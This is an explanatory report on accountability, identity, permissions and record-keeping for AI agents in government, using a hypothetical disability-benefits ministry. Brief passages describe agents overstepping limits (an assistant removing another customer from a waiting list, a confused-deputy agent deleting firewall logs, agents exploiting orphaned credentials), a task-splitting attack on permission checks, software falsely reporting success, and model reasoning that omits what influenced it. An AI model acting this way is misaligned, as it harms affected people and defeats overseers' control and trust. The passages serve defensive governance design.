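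The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* lists the minimum contents of the register, including a reference number, a description, the owner's name and email address, the stage (discover, operate or retire), two risk ratings and the date of the last assessment. High-risk uses also need dates for the last and next reviews. The list does not include the systems an agent can reach, the actions it can take or its previous owners. It has no separate technology type for agents, so an agent that enters decisions could appear under "generative AI" alongside a tool that drafts letters. Agencies may add fields, and a benefits ministry would want the legal provision behind the agent's powers, its current permissions, its technical identity, and the dates on which each owner started and finished.

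If nobody registers an agent, no review is scheduled and no official knows to preserve its log. A team might build one from office software the ministry already licenses, and the ministry would learn of it only from a complaint. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a technical registry of agents' identities and approved roles. Other systems then refuse any agent missing from the registry, and staff regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. If this registry and the register that names each agent's owner used the same reference number, an investigator could trace a logged action to the agent's owner.

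The Australian standard lets an agency split an owner's role, for example between a business area and a technology area. This can suit a complex service, since an expert in disability law rarely understands access tokens. But the policy director and the technology director may each assume that the other is watching the error rate. A ministry that splits the role should record who controls the permissions and who can stop the agent.

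Singapore's guidance allows a looser link. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and published version 1.5 in May. The responsible ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes four parts: limiting risks at the outset, making humans meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and preparing end users. According to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, each agent should have a supervisor, either a human user or a department, that authorises its actions. A department is less affected by staff turnover than a named person, but a parliamentary committee cannot easily question a department about a choice that no particular person made.

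Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* reports that the framework treats the spreading of accountability across several parties as a problem. The framework recommends assigning duties to decision-makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, and using contracts to do the same for outside companies. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the framework as guidance and recommendations, so it does not bind organisations.

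### The American memorandum M-25-21

In the United States, most of the rules come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), a memorandum known to officials as M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued it in April 2025, replacing a Biden administration memorandum. In it, OMB tells agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping safeguards for riskier uses. The memorandum has no separate rules for agents but covers AI with any degree of autonomy, except in national security systems. It does not cover software that only follows rules written by people.

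Each agency head must appoint a chief AI officer, who promotes AI, advises the agency's leaders, maintains the inventory of AI uses and oversees compliance. In the larger agencies, the officer must hold a senior executive post or equivalent, and a governance board under the deputy secretary co-ordinates AI work. Most agencies must publish their inventory at least once a year. Every agency must also publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036, or state that it does not use AI.

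The strictest rules apply to high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is one of the main grounds for a decision or action with legal or other significant consequences for matters such as civil rights, access to government services, safety or critical infrastructure. This holds with or without human oversight, so the benefit agent would almost certainly be high-impact even if an official approved every decision.

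Agencies must test high-impact AI before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide human oversight, take feedback from users and the public, and give affected people a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document these minimum practices, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

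The impact assessment makes a particular person answerable for a particular system. A reviewer who did not help develop the system provides comments on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk sees those comments and signs. Under the memorandum, agencies should place the decision to accept the risk at the lowest appropriate level. This puts the decision closer to people who know the service, but further from those who control budgets and deadlines.

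Agencies can avoid the minimum practices in two ways. A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots need no waiver if the chief AI officer certifies them and they stay limited in scale and duration, though the memorandum sets no maximum for either. During pilots, agencies should still let people opt out where possible and apply the minimum practices where practicable. Because many agencies are planning pilots of agents, some agents could handle real claims for months under this exemption.

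Agencies differ in what they disclose about waivers and in how they staff the chief AI officer post. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compared the compliance plans of four agencies. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration did not disclose whether they had issued waivers. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders expected to issue none, and the small agency was still developing its procedure. Langevin also found that some chief AI officers are career officials with dedicated staff, while others hold the post temporarily or alongside unrelated work. Agencies published most of their plans in September and October 2025, before the deadline for the minimum practices, so the plans are better evidence of capacity than of eventual compliance.

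### A separate identity for each agent

Computer systems recognise users by credentials such as passwords, keys and tokens, and the quickest way to get an agent working is to lend it an employee's. *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as already common. In the benefits ministry, the records system would show that one caseworker had opened 2,000 medical files in a day, and nobody could tell the caseworker's acts from the agent's. When the caseworker left, the ministry would have to either close the account, stopping the agent in the middle of its cases, or leave the agent with access that no current employee had approved.

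NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and access rights, with a recorded link to the user or system that operates it. The Australian Signals Directorate says each agent should also have unique cryptographic keys or certificates so that it can prove its identity.

Credentials that never expire create another weakness. Many of them work for anyone who holds them, and staff often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Short-lived credentials reduce the damage a stolen one can do. At the start of a job, the agent proves its identity to an identity service, which looks it up in the registry and issues a token for that job. The token names the agent, the permitted action and an expiry time, and carries a digital signature that other systems can check. A system can also require the sender to prove that it holds a matching secret key, so that a stolen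 token is useless on its own.

NIST is working on common practice in this area under its AI Agent Standards Initiative. The identity work began in February 2026 with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. Its questions include how an organisation might identify its agents and what information an identity should carry. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would examine how to trace an action to the agent's identity and then to the human authority who delegated the permissions.

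That is the link a ministry needs, but the work is at an early stage. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and the centre has published a summary of them. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI", and still describes the project as "potential". Agencies need not wait for it. NIST's specialists point out that existing standards, such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a program act for a user without the user's password, already support short-lived, narrowly limited tokens.

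### Setting permissions

A credential establishes which agent is making a request, and permissions determine what it may do. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving a user only the access a task requires. The benefit agent might be able to read medical and earnings records for open claims, send document requests and write draft decisions. It could not access closed claims, enter payments or change its own permissions. The register should record these permissions, who approved them and when they expire.

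Written instructions are a poor substitute for limited permissions, because an agent can misread them or get around them. In August 2026 an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes further ahead than the rules permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the user had not explicitly approved this and the agent could not undo it. If the booking system had properly restricted customers to their own entries, the agent could not have removed the other customer.

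The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and has broad permission to change files on an organisation's computers. A malicious employee who isn't allowed to delete the firewall logs asks the agent to apply an update and clean up the logs, and it does both. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, because the agent uses its greater permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. If the agent had only had permission to change update files, it could not have deleted the logs.

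The same guidance, announced on 1 May by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), also advises organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Deciding disability claims from medical records is both risky and sensitive. The guidance is not binding, so a ministry may still use an agent for this, but it would be going against the advice of security agencies in five countries and should record who accepted the risk.

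In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind suggest basing an agent's permissions on the stakes of its task. Agents would have standing access for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. In areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, an agent would get access only for the length of a task, and a person would approve that access first if necessary.

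### From official to agent to sub-agent

An agent often splits a job among sub-agents, which are agents that it starts or calls for part of the work. A sub-agent should receive no more power than its parent, and usually less. Suppose P₀ is the set of permissions that the responsible official grants on the ministry's behalf, P₁ is the agent's set for one claim and P₂ is the sub-agent's set. The rule is then

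P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

where ⊆ means "contains nothing outside". Expiry times follow the same order, so a sub-agent's token cannot outlast its parent's.

In the benefits ministry, the official might approve the agent for 90 days. The agent may read records for open claims, request documents, prepare decisions and pass reading tasks to sub-agents. When a claim arrives, the agent requests a token from the identity service. The service checks that the agent is in the registry and has a current owner, that its approval is still in force and that the claim is open. It then issues a token that covers only this claim and lasts 30 minutes.

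The agent needs a hospital report, so it starts a records sub-agent and requests a narrower token for it. The token lets the sub-agent read the claimant's medical records from the past two years and expires after five minutes. The service checks that the agent holds these permissions and that the official allowed it to pass them on. Tomašev and colleagues treat permission to delegate a task as separate from permission to do it, because an agent that can do a task may not be able to judge which other agents are capable or trustworthy. The service records the whole chain of grants, from the official to the sub-agent.

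The sub-agent presents its token to the medical records system, which checks the signature, the expiry time, the sender's identity and whether the token covers the requested record. It also queries a central policy service for any revoked links in the chain. If every check succeeds, the records system releases the report. The sub-agent returns a summary to the agent, with a list of the records it read and any that the system withheld.

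The list of withheld records can decide the case. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes an analyst who asks a group of agents to summarise a company's liabilities. The retrieval agent can open the main files but not a restricted memo about a possible further liability. The analyst may receive a partial summary, but the system must not present it as complete. In the ministry, the restricted document could be the psychiatric report that supports the claim. If the system did not list the report as withheld, the ministry would wrongly refuse the claim even though every permission had worked as intended.

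Tallam uses the term "authorization propagation" for the problem of keeping permissions valid while agents delegate tasks and combine data. Checking each request separately is not enough, because a series of permitted actions can have a result that nobody authorized. One sub-agent might read payment addresses while another reads which charities support a claimant, and the combined data could reveal that the claimant lives in a women's refuge. Tallam cites an attack that breaks a legitimate request into harmless-looking tasks that together violate security policy, with a 71% success rate across 14 business scenarios. There is no general solution, but a ministry can forbid certain combinations and record which sources contributed to each result.

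Permissions can also fail without an attacker. Tallam reports that software on one commercial AI platform was supposed to confine each user's session to a particular workspace. When it failed to apply that limit, it continued under a general login, so requests reached data outside the workspace. In a related fault, the software reported success even though it had not applied the limit. The fix for the first fault was to reject the request whenever the limit failed. Tallam works for an AI company and describes a single platform, so the account does not establish how common such faults are. A ministry can still test whether a failed limit leaves an agent with more access or less.

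### What revocation does

If the official revokes the benefit agent's approval, the identity service stops issuing tokens to the agent and to every sub-agent below it. Systems that consult the policy service on every request immediately reject tokens already in use, but systems that check only the signature and expiry time accept those tokens until they expire.

The benefit agent handles 2,000 claims in an eight-hour day, or 250 an hour. If each claim takes 12 requests to other systems, the agent makes 3,000 requests an hour. If the ministry had given it one general token instead of a token for each claim, a token with an hour left after revocation would allow up to 3,000 more requests, and one with five minutes left would allow up to 250. The maximum number of further requests is the agent's speed multiplied by the remaining time, so a faster agent can do more harm before the same token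 expires.

Tallam therefore favours a method by the researcher Parakhin that limits how many times each token can be used. A token good for 12 requests allows at most 12 after it is revoked, however fast the agent works. The ministry must also limit how many tokens are in use at once, because 20 such tokens would allow 240 requests.

A ministry must also choose when to check permissions. If it checks only at the start of a case, the agent may keep reading records after the claimant has withdrawn the claim. Checking at each access prevents this but can leave a case half finished. A final check before the agent delivers its result stops an improper disclosure, but only after the agent has read the data.

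Revoking an agent's access does not reverse a refusal it has already entered or recall a medical report it has copied into another file. Staff have to follow the recorded chain to find every result that depended on that access. Tomašev and colleagues would also cut off access automatically when monitoring detects suspicious behaviour. This would be quicker than waiting for an official, but a false alarm would halt everyone's claims, so the ministry would need staff ready to take over.

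### Suppliers and liability firebreaks

The benefit agent might call a supplier's translation agent, which calls an agent from another company. The responsible official cannot practically inspect the other company's software. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each party check the one directly below it and pass a signed report upwards. The ministry would then rely on how well its supplier checks others, so an independent body would have to certify the supplier's monitoring.

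One proposal for long chains of delegation is to set "liability firebreaks", points fixed by contract at which an agent must either assume full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human who authorised the task to renew its authority. An agent that assumes liability in effect insures the user against the failures of sub-agents.

Assuming liability makes sense only if a company is responsible for the agent. A supplier could agree by contract to be liable for its own agents and those of its subcontractors, but claimants would still dispute a refusal with the ministry that made it. Transferring liability between two agents of the same ministry would change nothing, so only the duty to stop is useful there. The ministry could require a stop before an agent uses a new outside service or takes a step that is hard to reverse. Too many stops would defeat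 the purpose because, as NIST's specialists warn, people who face constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading. Firebreaks are so far a design idea with no results from practice.

### Renewal, handover and retirement

Permissions need an end date so that somebody has to decide whether to renew them. At renewal, the owner compares the permissions the agent holds with those it has used, removes the surplus and records the reason for keeping the rest. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a fictional purchasing agent whose organisation gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, gains the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

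When an official leaves, Australian and American rules require notice of some changes but do not require the official to hand the agent over to a successor. Singapore's framework is guidance, so it cannot require a handover.

| Role | What the rules require when the person changes |
|---|---|
| Accountable official (Australia) | The agency notifies the Digital Transformation Agency and provides contact details |
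| Accountable use case owner (Australia) | The agency should keep its register up to date, and must share it with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months |
| Chief AI officer (United States) | The agency notifies OMB within 30 days of a change or vacancy |
| Official who accepted the risk of a high-impact use (United States) | No notice; the signature remains in the impact assessment |
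| Supervising user or department (Singapore) | No binding duty |

Notice gives the central body a contact, but it doesn't inform the successor about the agent. It can also miss people who serve briefly. For example, an Australian use case owner who served for four months might not appear in any of the six-monthly copies.

In the hypothetical ministry, the wrongful refusal happens under the first responsible official and is discovered under the fourth, so knowledge of it has to be passed on through three handovers. A useful handover file would contain the agent's legal basis, every change to its permissions, its sub-agents and suppliers, known faults, open complaints and the risks that earlier officials accepted. The successor would sign for the file, and the predecessor would lose control of the agent's permissions on the same day. From then on, the successor would have to explain and correct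 past decisions but would not be blamed for making them.

An agent typically keeps its access after its owner leaves because nothing in the software depends on the owner. A ministry can prevent this by linking the identity service to its staff records. If an owner leaves and nobody takes over within a few days, the identity service could stop renewing the agent's tokens or restrict the agent to reading and drafting. If the agent's work cannot be interrupted, the ministry should name a deputy owner in advance.

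When staff retire an agent, they revoke its credentials, delete its keys, shut down its sub-agents and remove it from other systems' lists of approved users. NIST's specialists warn that agents may find orphaned credentials, which no longer belong to anyone, and use them to gain more access. A forgotten key could give the next agent powers that no official granted it. The register entry should remain, with a retirement date, because the claimant in the ninth year will ask about an agent that may no longer exist.

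### The problem of many hands

So many people contribute to a government decision that it can be hard to establish who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. In the case of the refused disability claim, everyone involved can blame someone else and be partly right. One company trained the model and another built the agent. A purchasing team chose the agent, an engineer set its permissions, a manager wanted faster decisions, and a caseworker may have approved the refusal.

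Sub-agents make it harder to trace responsibility for an error. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, planning, retrieval and execution agents jointly produce a wrong payment or record. Their logs are fragmented, so investigators struggle to establish which agent or design choice caused the error.

Bovens distinguishes several ways for a forum, such as a court or parliamentary committee, to assign responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. It can hold the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top, or every member equally, or each individual for their own contribution. Naming an owner for an agent resembles holding the person at the top to account, except that the owner is much closer to the system. The forum then has somebody to question, and the owner has a reason to ask questions before launch.

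An owner of Robodebt who had to sign a statement that income averaging was lawful would have had good reason to get written advice. But the scheme went ahead despite advice the department already had. A signature would have made that choice easier to trace, though it might not have prevented it.

Naming one person can also create a scapegoat. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who have little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails. A use case owner would be in this position if a more senior official had set the launch date, the supplier controlled updates and only the technology department could switch the agent off. An official responsible for forty agents may also have too little control, since nobody can follow that many closely.

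Whether an owner is a scapegoat depends on the powers that come with the post. The official should be able to refuse a launch, narrow the agent's permissions and stop it without asking anyone, and should have staff who can investigate errors. If a ministry will not give the owner these powers, it should name the person who has them. The ministry should also keep a separate record of who chose the supplier, set the permissions, accepted the risk and approved each change. The owner is the first to answer questions about the refused claim, but may have made none of the choices that caused it.

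### Proposals for public registries

If a bank's agent contacts the ministry's agent about a payment, neither organisation can use the other's internal register to look up who answers for its agent. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose an independent legal registry that would tie every agent to one or more legal persons, such as a company or a public body. Legal documents that software can read would define the agent's authority, and a program would check them whenever the agent acted. Organisations could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical standards can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

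This is still a proposal. Open questions include who would govern the registry, what legislation it would need and whether it would work in practice. If every action required a check against the registry, its failure could stop agents in many organisations at once.

The registry would help most where people do not know whose agent they are dealing with. The disability claimant already knows that the ministry is responsible, but needs to find out which official, permissions and model were in place on the day of the refusal. Publishing more of what agencies already record would be a smaller step toward providing that information. American agencies must publish their inventories, while Australian agencies are only required to share their registers with the Digital Transformation Agency.

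## Logs, official records and how long they are kept

If the benefits ministry kept its register well, it can look up who owned its agent on the day the disability claim was refused and which permissions the agent held. The claimant appeals seven years later, and the tribunal needs to know much more, including what the agent read, which rules applied and whether any official checked the result. The officials involved have probably moved on, so the answers depend on the records the ministry kept.

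Some of the evidence will be in the agent's log, the machine-made account of its inputs, steps, tool calls and outputs. An engineer can often delete a log to save space, but a public body must by law keep an official record and may destroy it only under an approved schedule. It therefore matters which parts of the log count as official records and how long they must be kept.

### What has to survive

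| Evidence | What the ministry should keep | What the tribunal can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The claim form and every message to the agent, as received | Whether the claimant supplied the decisive fact |
| Model and prompt | The exact model version, its settings and the full text of its standing instructions | Whether the ministry's own instructions contributed to the error |
| Rules in force | The statute, guidance and benefit rates on that date | Whether the refusal was lawful at the time |
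| Tool calls | Each request to another system, with the time and the reply | Whether a search failed or returned another person's file |
| Retrieved documents | A fixed copy of each document, and a list of any that a system withheld | What information the agent used |
| Permissions | The permissions in force, and who granted them | Whether the agent had permission to enter a refusal |
| Human interventions | Who looked at the case, when, what they saw and what they changed | Whether an official made the decision |
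| Outcome | The decision letter and the entry in the payment system | What the ministry decided, and when it told the claimant |

Jones Walker, an American law firm, gives a similar list for organisations that may have to reconstruct how AI contributed to a decision. It also warns that a supplier's terms may prevent a customer from retrieving prompts, outputs or logs.

The ministry needs copies of documents because links are unreliable over seven years. If the hospital corrects an ambiguous sentence in the medical report in year four, a link in the log will lead to the corrected report, and the tribunal might conclude that the agent ignored a clear statement. The same applies to guidance that the ministry edits in place on a web page.

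The ministry should save what the agent produced, because running the case again is a poor substitute for a record. The supplier has probably retired the model, and even the same model can answer the same question differently, since most systems choose their words partly at random. A rerun that approved the claim would therefore not establish what happened the first time.

### Tamper-evident logs

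An official or supplier who expects blame may want to alter a log. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable by means of a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short value of fixed length. The same data always give the same value, called a hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find different data that produce it. Each entry carries the hash of the entry before it, so every hash depends on the whole log up to that point:

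hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, hₙ is its hash and H is the hash function.

Real hash functions such as SHA-256 take too long to work out by hand, but a simplified one shows the principle. It starts with a hash of 1. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent opens a medical report of 14 pages | 7 × 1 + 14 = 21 | 021 |
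| 2. The agent notes that the claimant can walk 200 metres | 7 × 21 + 200 = 347 | 347 |
| 3. The agent sets the payment at 0 | 7 × 347 + 0 = 2,429 | 429 |

The report actually gave the distance as 20 metres. If somebody later changes the second entry to 20 to hide the misreading, its hash becomes 167 and the last hash becomes 169. Anyone who kept the original 429 can tell that the log has changed. The toy function is easy to defeat, because changing the third entry to 260 as well would bring back 429. There is no practical way to do this with SHA-256.

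A person who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recalculate every later hash. The ministry therefore has to deposit the latest hash with someone outside its control, such as the audit office, perhaps every evening. Entries made since the last deposit can still be altered without detection.

An intact hash chain shows only that nobody changed the entries after the hash left the building. It does not show that an entry was accurate when the agent made it. In the example, the log is unaltered but records 200 metres where the report has 20. The chain also does not reveal actions that the software never logged, or establish who was behind an action if somebody used another person's credentials.

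Privacy law may require staff to delete a medical report, but deleting it from inside a log entry would break the chain. A better design puts only the report's hash in the log and keeps the report elsewhere, so staff can delete the report and still verify the rest of the log. For short pieces of data such as a date of birth, the software must mix in a secret random value before hashing, or an outsider could try every possible date until one matched. Researchers have broken two hash functions that were once standard, MD5 and SHA-1, so a ministry that keeps logs for decades will have to hash them again with a newer function before the old one becomes unsafe.

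### Why a log does not explain a decision

Even a complete, unaltered log may not show why an agent refused a claim. It might record that the agent opened a psychiatric report and a physiotherapist's letter shortly before the refusal, but not which of them, if either, affected the decision.

Many models also write out reasoning before they act, and an agent's log can include this text or a summary of it. Like the reasons an agent gives on request, this text may leave out something that influenced the answer, and an official can't tell from one plausible paragraph whether it has. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Suppliers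 have since replaced both models, and later ones may mention such influences more or less often.

A more reliable method is to change one fact and run the case again. If the agent consistently refuses the claim when the walking distance is 200 metres and approves it when the distance is 20, the distance affected the decision. Because answers vary, staff would have to run each version several times, with the same model, instructions and documents as in the original case. The ministry is on its sixth model by the time the appeal arrives, so it would need to have run these tests on a sample of cases while the original model was still in service, and filed the results.

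The tribunal may not need to know why the agent went wrong. It can correct the result by deciding the claim again from the medical report and the rules in force. The cause matters more for other claimants. If the agent misread distances in one hospital's reports, the ministry can search its logs for every walking distance the agent noted and compare each with the source document. This requires the logged values and the documents, but not the model's own explanation of what it did.

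### The US National Archives memorandum

On 21 August 2026, the US National Archives sent federal agencies its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. In a cover note of the same title, Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, wrote that the guidance covers only duties under that Act and does not set policy on privacy, security or the disclosure of evidence in lawsuits.

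The Federal Records Act defines a record in two parts. An agency must have made or received the information under federal law or in the course of public business. The information must also be "preserved or appropriate for preservation", either as evidence of what the government did or because the data are valuable in themselves. Using an AI platform therefore does not automatically create a federal record. What matters is how the agency creates, keeps and uses the material. The National Archives tells agencies to consider whether they

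- used it in official business
- relied on it in making a decision
- circulated it to others
- integrated it into their systems
- had control of it
- must keep it for business or legal reasons.

In the memorandum, an audit trail is a log of a user's queries and results. If an employee turns this feature on as a personal memory aid and never shares the results, the trail is probably a personal file. An agency may also log everything its staff do on an AI platform, but keeping that log inside the AI system does not alone make it a federal record. It becomes one if, for example, the security department captures part of it to investigate an employee suspected of misusing the system.

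Similarly, an agency has not necessarily "received" text that a supplier's service such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains, unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes. However, the Archives also counts information as "made" by an agency if a contractor creates it on the agency's behalf. A supplier that runs a benefit agent under contract may be doing that, so the agency could make a case either that it made the agent's log or that it neither made nor received it.

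The Archives has treated other outside platforms differently. Its *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications* reminds agencies that the Act covers official business on services such as Signal and WhatsApp, and suggests using automated tools to capture every message. An official who discusses a claim with a colleague on WhatsApp may therefore have a clearer duty to save the conversation than one who discusses it with a chatbot.

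Agencies need to keep some records only briefly. A transitory record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for any legal or financial obligation. Staff can destroy it once it has served its purpose. An intermediary record is one that staff use to create a later record, and they can destroy it as soon as the later record exists. All other records follow the schedule for the finished product. The use of AI is "secondary", so a report written with AI has the same retention period as any other report of its kind.

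Suppose an American agency used the benefit agent. The refusal letter and the payment entry would certainly be records. The agent's standing instructions probably would be too, because the memorandum counts code written by or for an agency as a record. The commercial model would not be a record, so the Act would not require anyone to preserve it. The agent's note that the claimant could walk 200 metres is the most important evidence, but its status is unclear. A records officer could treat it as an intermediary record and approve its destruction on the day the letter went out.

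That would be a poor reading of the memorandum, because the Archives also reminds agencies in it that their records policies must protect the legal and financial rights of people affected by their decisions. An agency that refuses benefits knows that some claimants will appeal, so it has a legal reason to keep the note from the start. But the memorandum leaves that judgement mainly to each agency. The example of the investigation also suggests preserving a log only when somebody needs it, which is risky because the log may no longer exist by the time of the appeal.

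Much of this difficulty arises because the Archives wrote about chatbots. The five common uses of AI it lists are answering research questions, summarising documents, writing first drafts, transcribing or summarising meetings, and revising documents. In each case a person receives the text and chooses whether to use it, so the Archives can sensibly make that choice the test. When an agent enters a refusal by itself, nobody makes that choice about the dozen steps that led to it. The Archives expects AI use to evolve and may issue more guidance.

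### Arguments over the Archives' approach

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, a critique on the legal website Just Security, that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. The memorandum's wording gives this objection some support, because whether material is a record depends partly on whether the agency captured it, and the agency decides what to capture. No approved schedule protects material that is not a record, so an agency that leaves its logs on a supplier's platform may never have to account for losing them.

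The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition argues in *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) that prompts, training data and programming together determine a chatbot's results, so the public is entitled to know about all of them, just as it is entitled to know which people helped to form a policy. Full disclosure would be hard because agencies rarely have a commercial model's training data. Disclosing prompts is more realistic. According to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*, North Carolina's retention rules already apply to prompts as well as AI-generated records, although confidentiality laws can prevent their release.

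The best case for the Archives' position starts with the law, which has never required officials to keep every rough note or abandoned draft. One of the memorandum's examples is an employee who asks an AI platform some early questions for a white paper, then changes topic and never uses the answers. The public would learn almost nothing about the government from those questions, and keeping them for years might discourage staff from exploring ideas that turn out to be wrong.

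The cost of storage is a fairly weak argument against keeping full records. If the benefit agent's full record took up 5 megabytes per claim, ten years of claims would come to 25 terabytes, which a cloud provider would store for a few hundred dollars a month. Labour is much more expensive, because someone has to protect the files, move them to new formats, search them when a request arrives and black out other people's details before release.

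Privacy is the more serious concern. A full log of the agent's work would hold medical evidence about millions of people, much of it copied from systems with stricter controls, and one break-in could expose it all. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) tells staff to minimise the data they collect and to keep sensitive information out of prompts. Jones Walker notes that privacy rules may favour deleting material that litigation rules require an organisation to preserve, leaving employees with several policies and no single answer about what to keep.

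These arguments are persuasive for an employee's private research but much weaker for an agent whose work ends in a refusal, because the person affected has a direct interest in the evidence. A ministry could base its test on the legal effect of the agent's work. If a run changed somebody's rights or payments, the whole run would become an official record as soon as it ended. If the agent only helped an employee think, the Archives' existing tests would apply.

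The Archives already accepts a similar approach for email. Its voluntary Capstone policy, announced in 2014, was meant to relieve employees of filing messages by hand, according to a declaration by Baron (2026) in a lawsuit over presidential records. Some employees had previously been told to print their emails. Under Capstone, an agency archives whole accounts automatically and sets the retention period by the holder's post, with senior officials' mail kept permanently. Baron does not apply the idea to AI, but it would suit agents well. An agency could set the retention period for an agent's logs by what the agent is allowed to do, and officials would not have to decide which of several thousand daily entries mattered.

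### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce or withdraw them, so this requirement would almost certainly apply to the benefit agent.

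The Act details the required contents of logs only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. No such list applies to a benefit agent, so a log that named the medical report the agent opened, but kept no copy of it, could arguably satisfy Article 12.

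Articles 19 and 26 require the company that provides the system and the body that uses it to each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Because the duty covers only logs under their control, it leaves a gap if neither the ministry nor its direct supplier holds the model company's logs. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. An investigator in year nine might therefore find a full description of how the agent was supposed to work but no record of what it did in the case under investigation.

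These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems that were already in use comply.

Six months is a minimum, and the "appropriate" period for benefit decisions should be much longer. People can challenge these decisions for years, so a ministry that deletes its logs after six months would have trouble justifying it. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, and a cautious lawyer may see six months as the safe choice. National law can settle the matter by linking the retention period to the time allowed for appeals and corrections.

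### Paragraph (f) of the American procurement clause

American agencies can also obtain logs through their contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has adopted clause GSAR 552.239-7001 for purchases of large language models. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, covers agentic systems and overrides conflicting commercial terms. GSA issued it as a deviation from its regulations, so it applies before the formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contracting officers may choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts, and GSA can still rescind it.

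Paragraph (f), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), sets out a duty to provide a summary of the intermediate actions the system recorded, which model it sent each task to, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The agency must be able to obtain the summary through a documented software interface that includes an administrative audit trail. The clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so an agency cannot later present it to a tribunal as the agent's reasons.

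The duty covers only functions the system performs and records. If an agent does not log the sources it retrieves, the summary can omit them. If a required capability is missing when the contract begins, the supplier must make its best efforts to develop it and offer an interim method.

In the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), contractors had objected that most of them build services on models they do not run, and that they could not compel a model company to disclose intermediate steps or keep audit logs. They also disputed who owned the logs. The June draft counted metadata and logs as government data, except for technical data that revealed nothing about the government. The coalition wanted contractors to keep security logs and usage metrics that contained no government data. According to Wiley, the final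 definition of government data excludes "technical system-level generated information". Before signing, an agency should establish which of its agent's logs the supplier thinks this exclusion covers.

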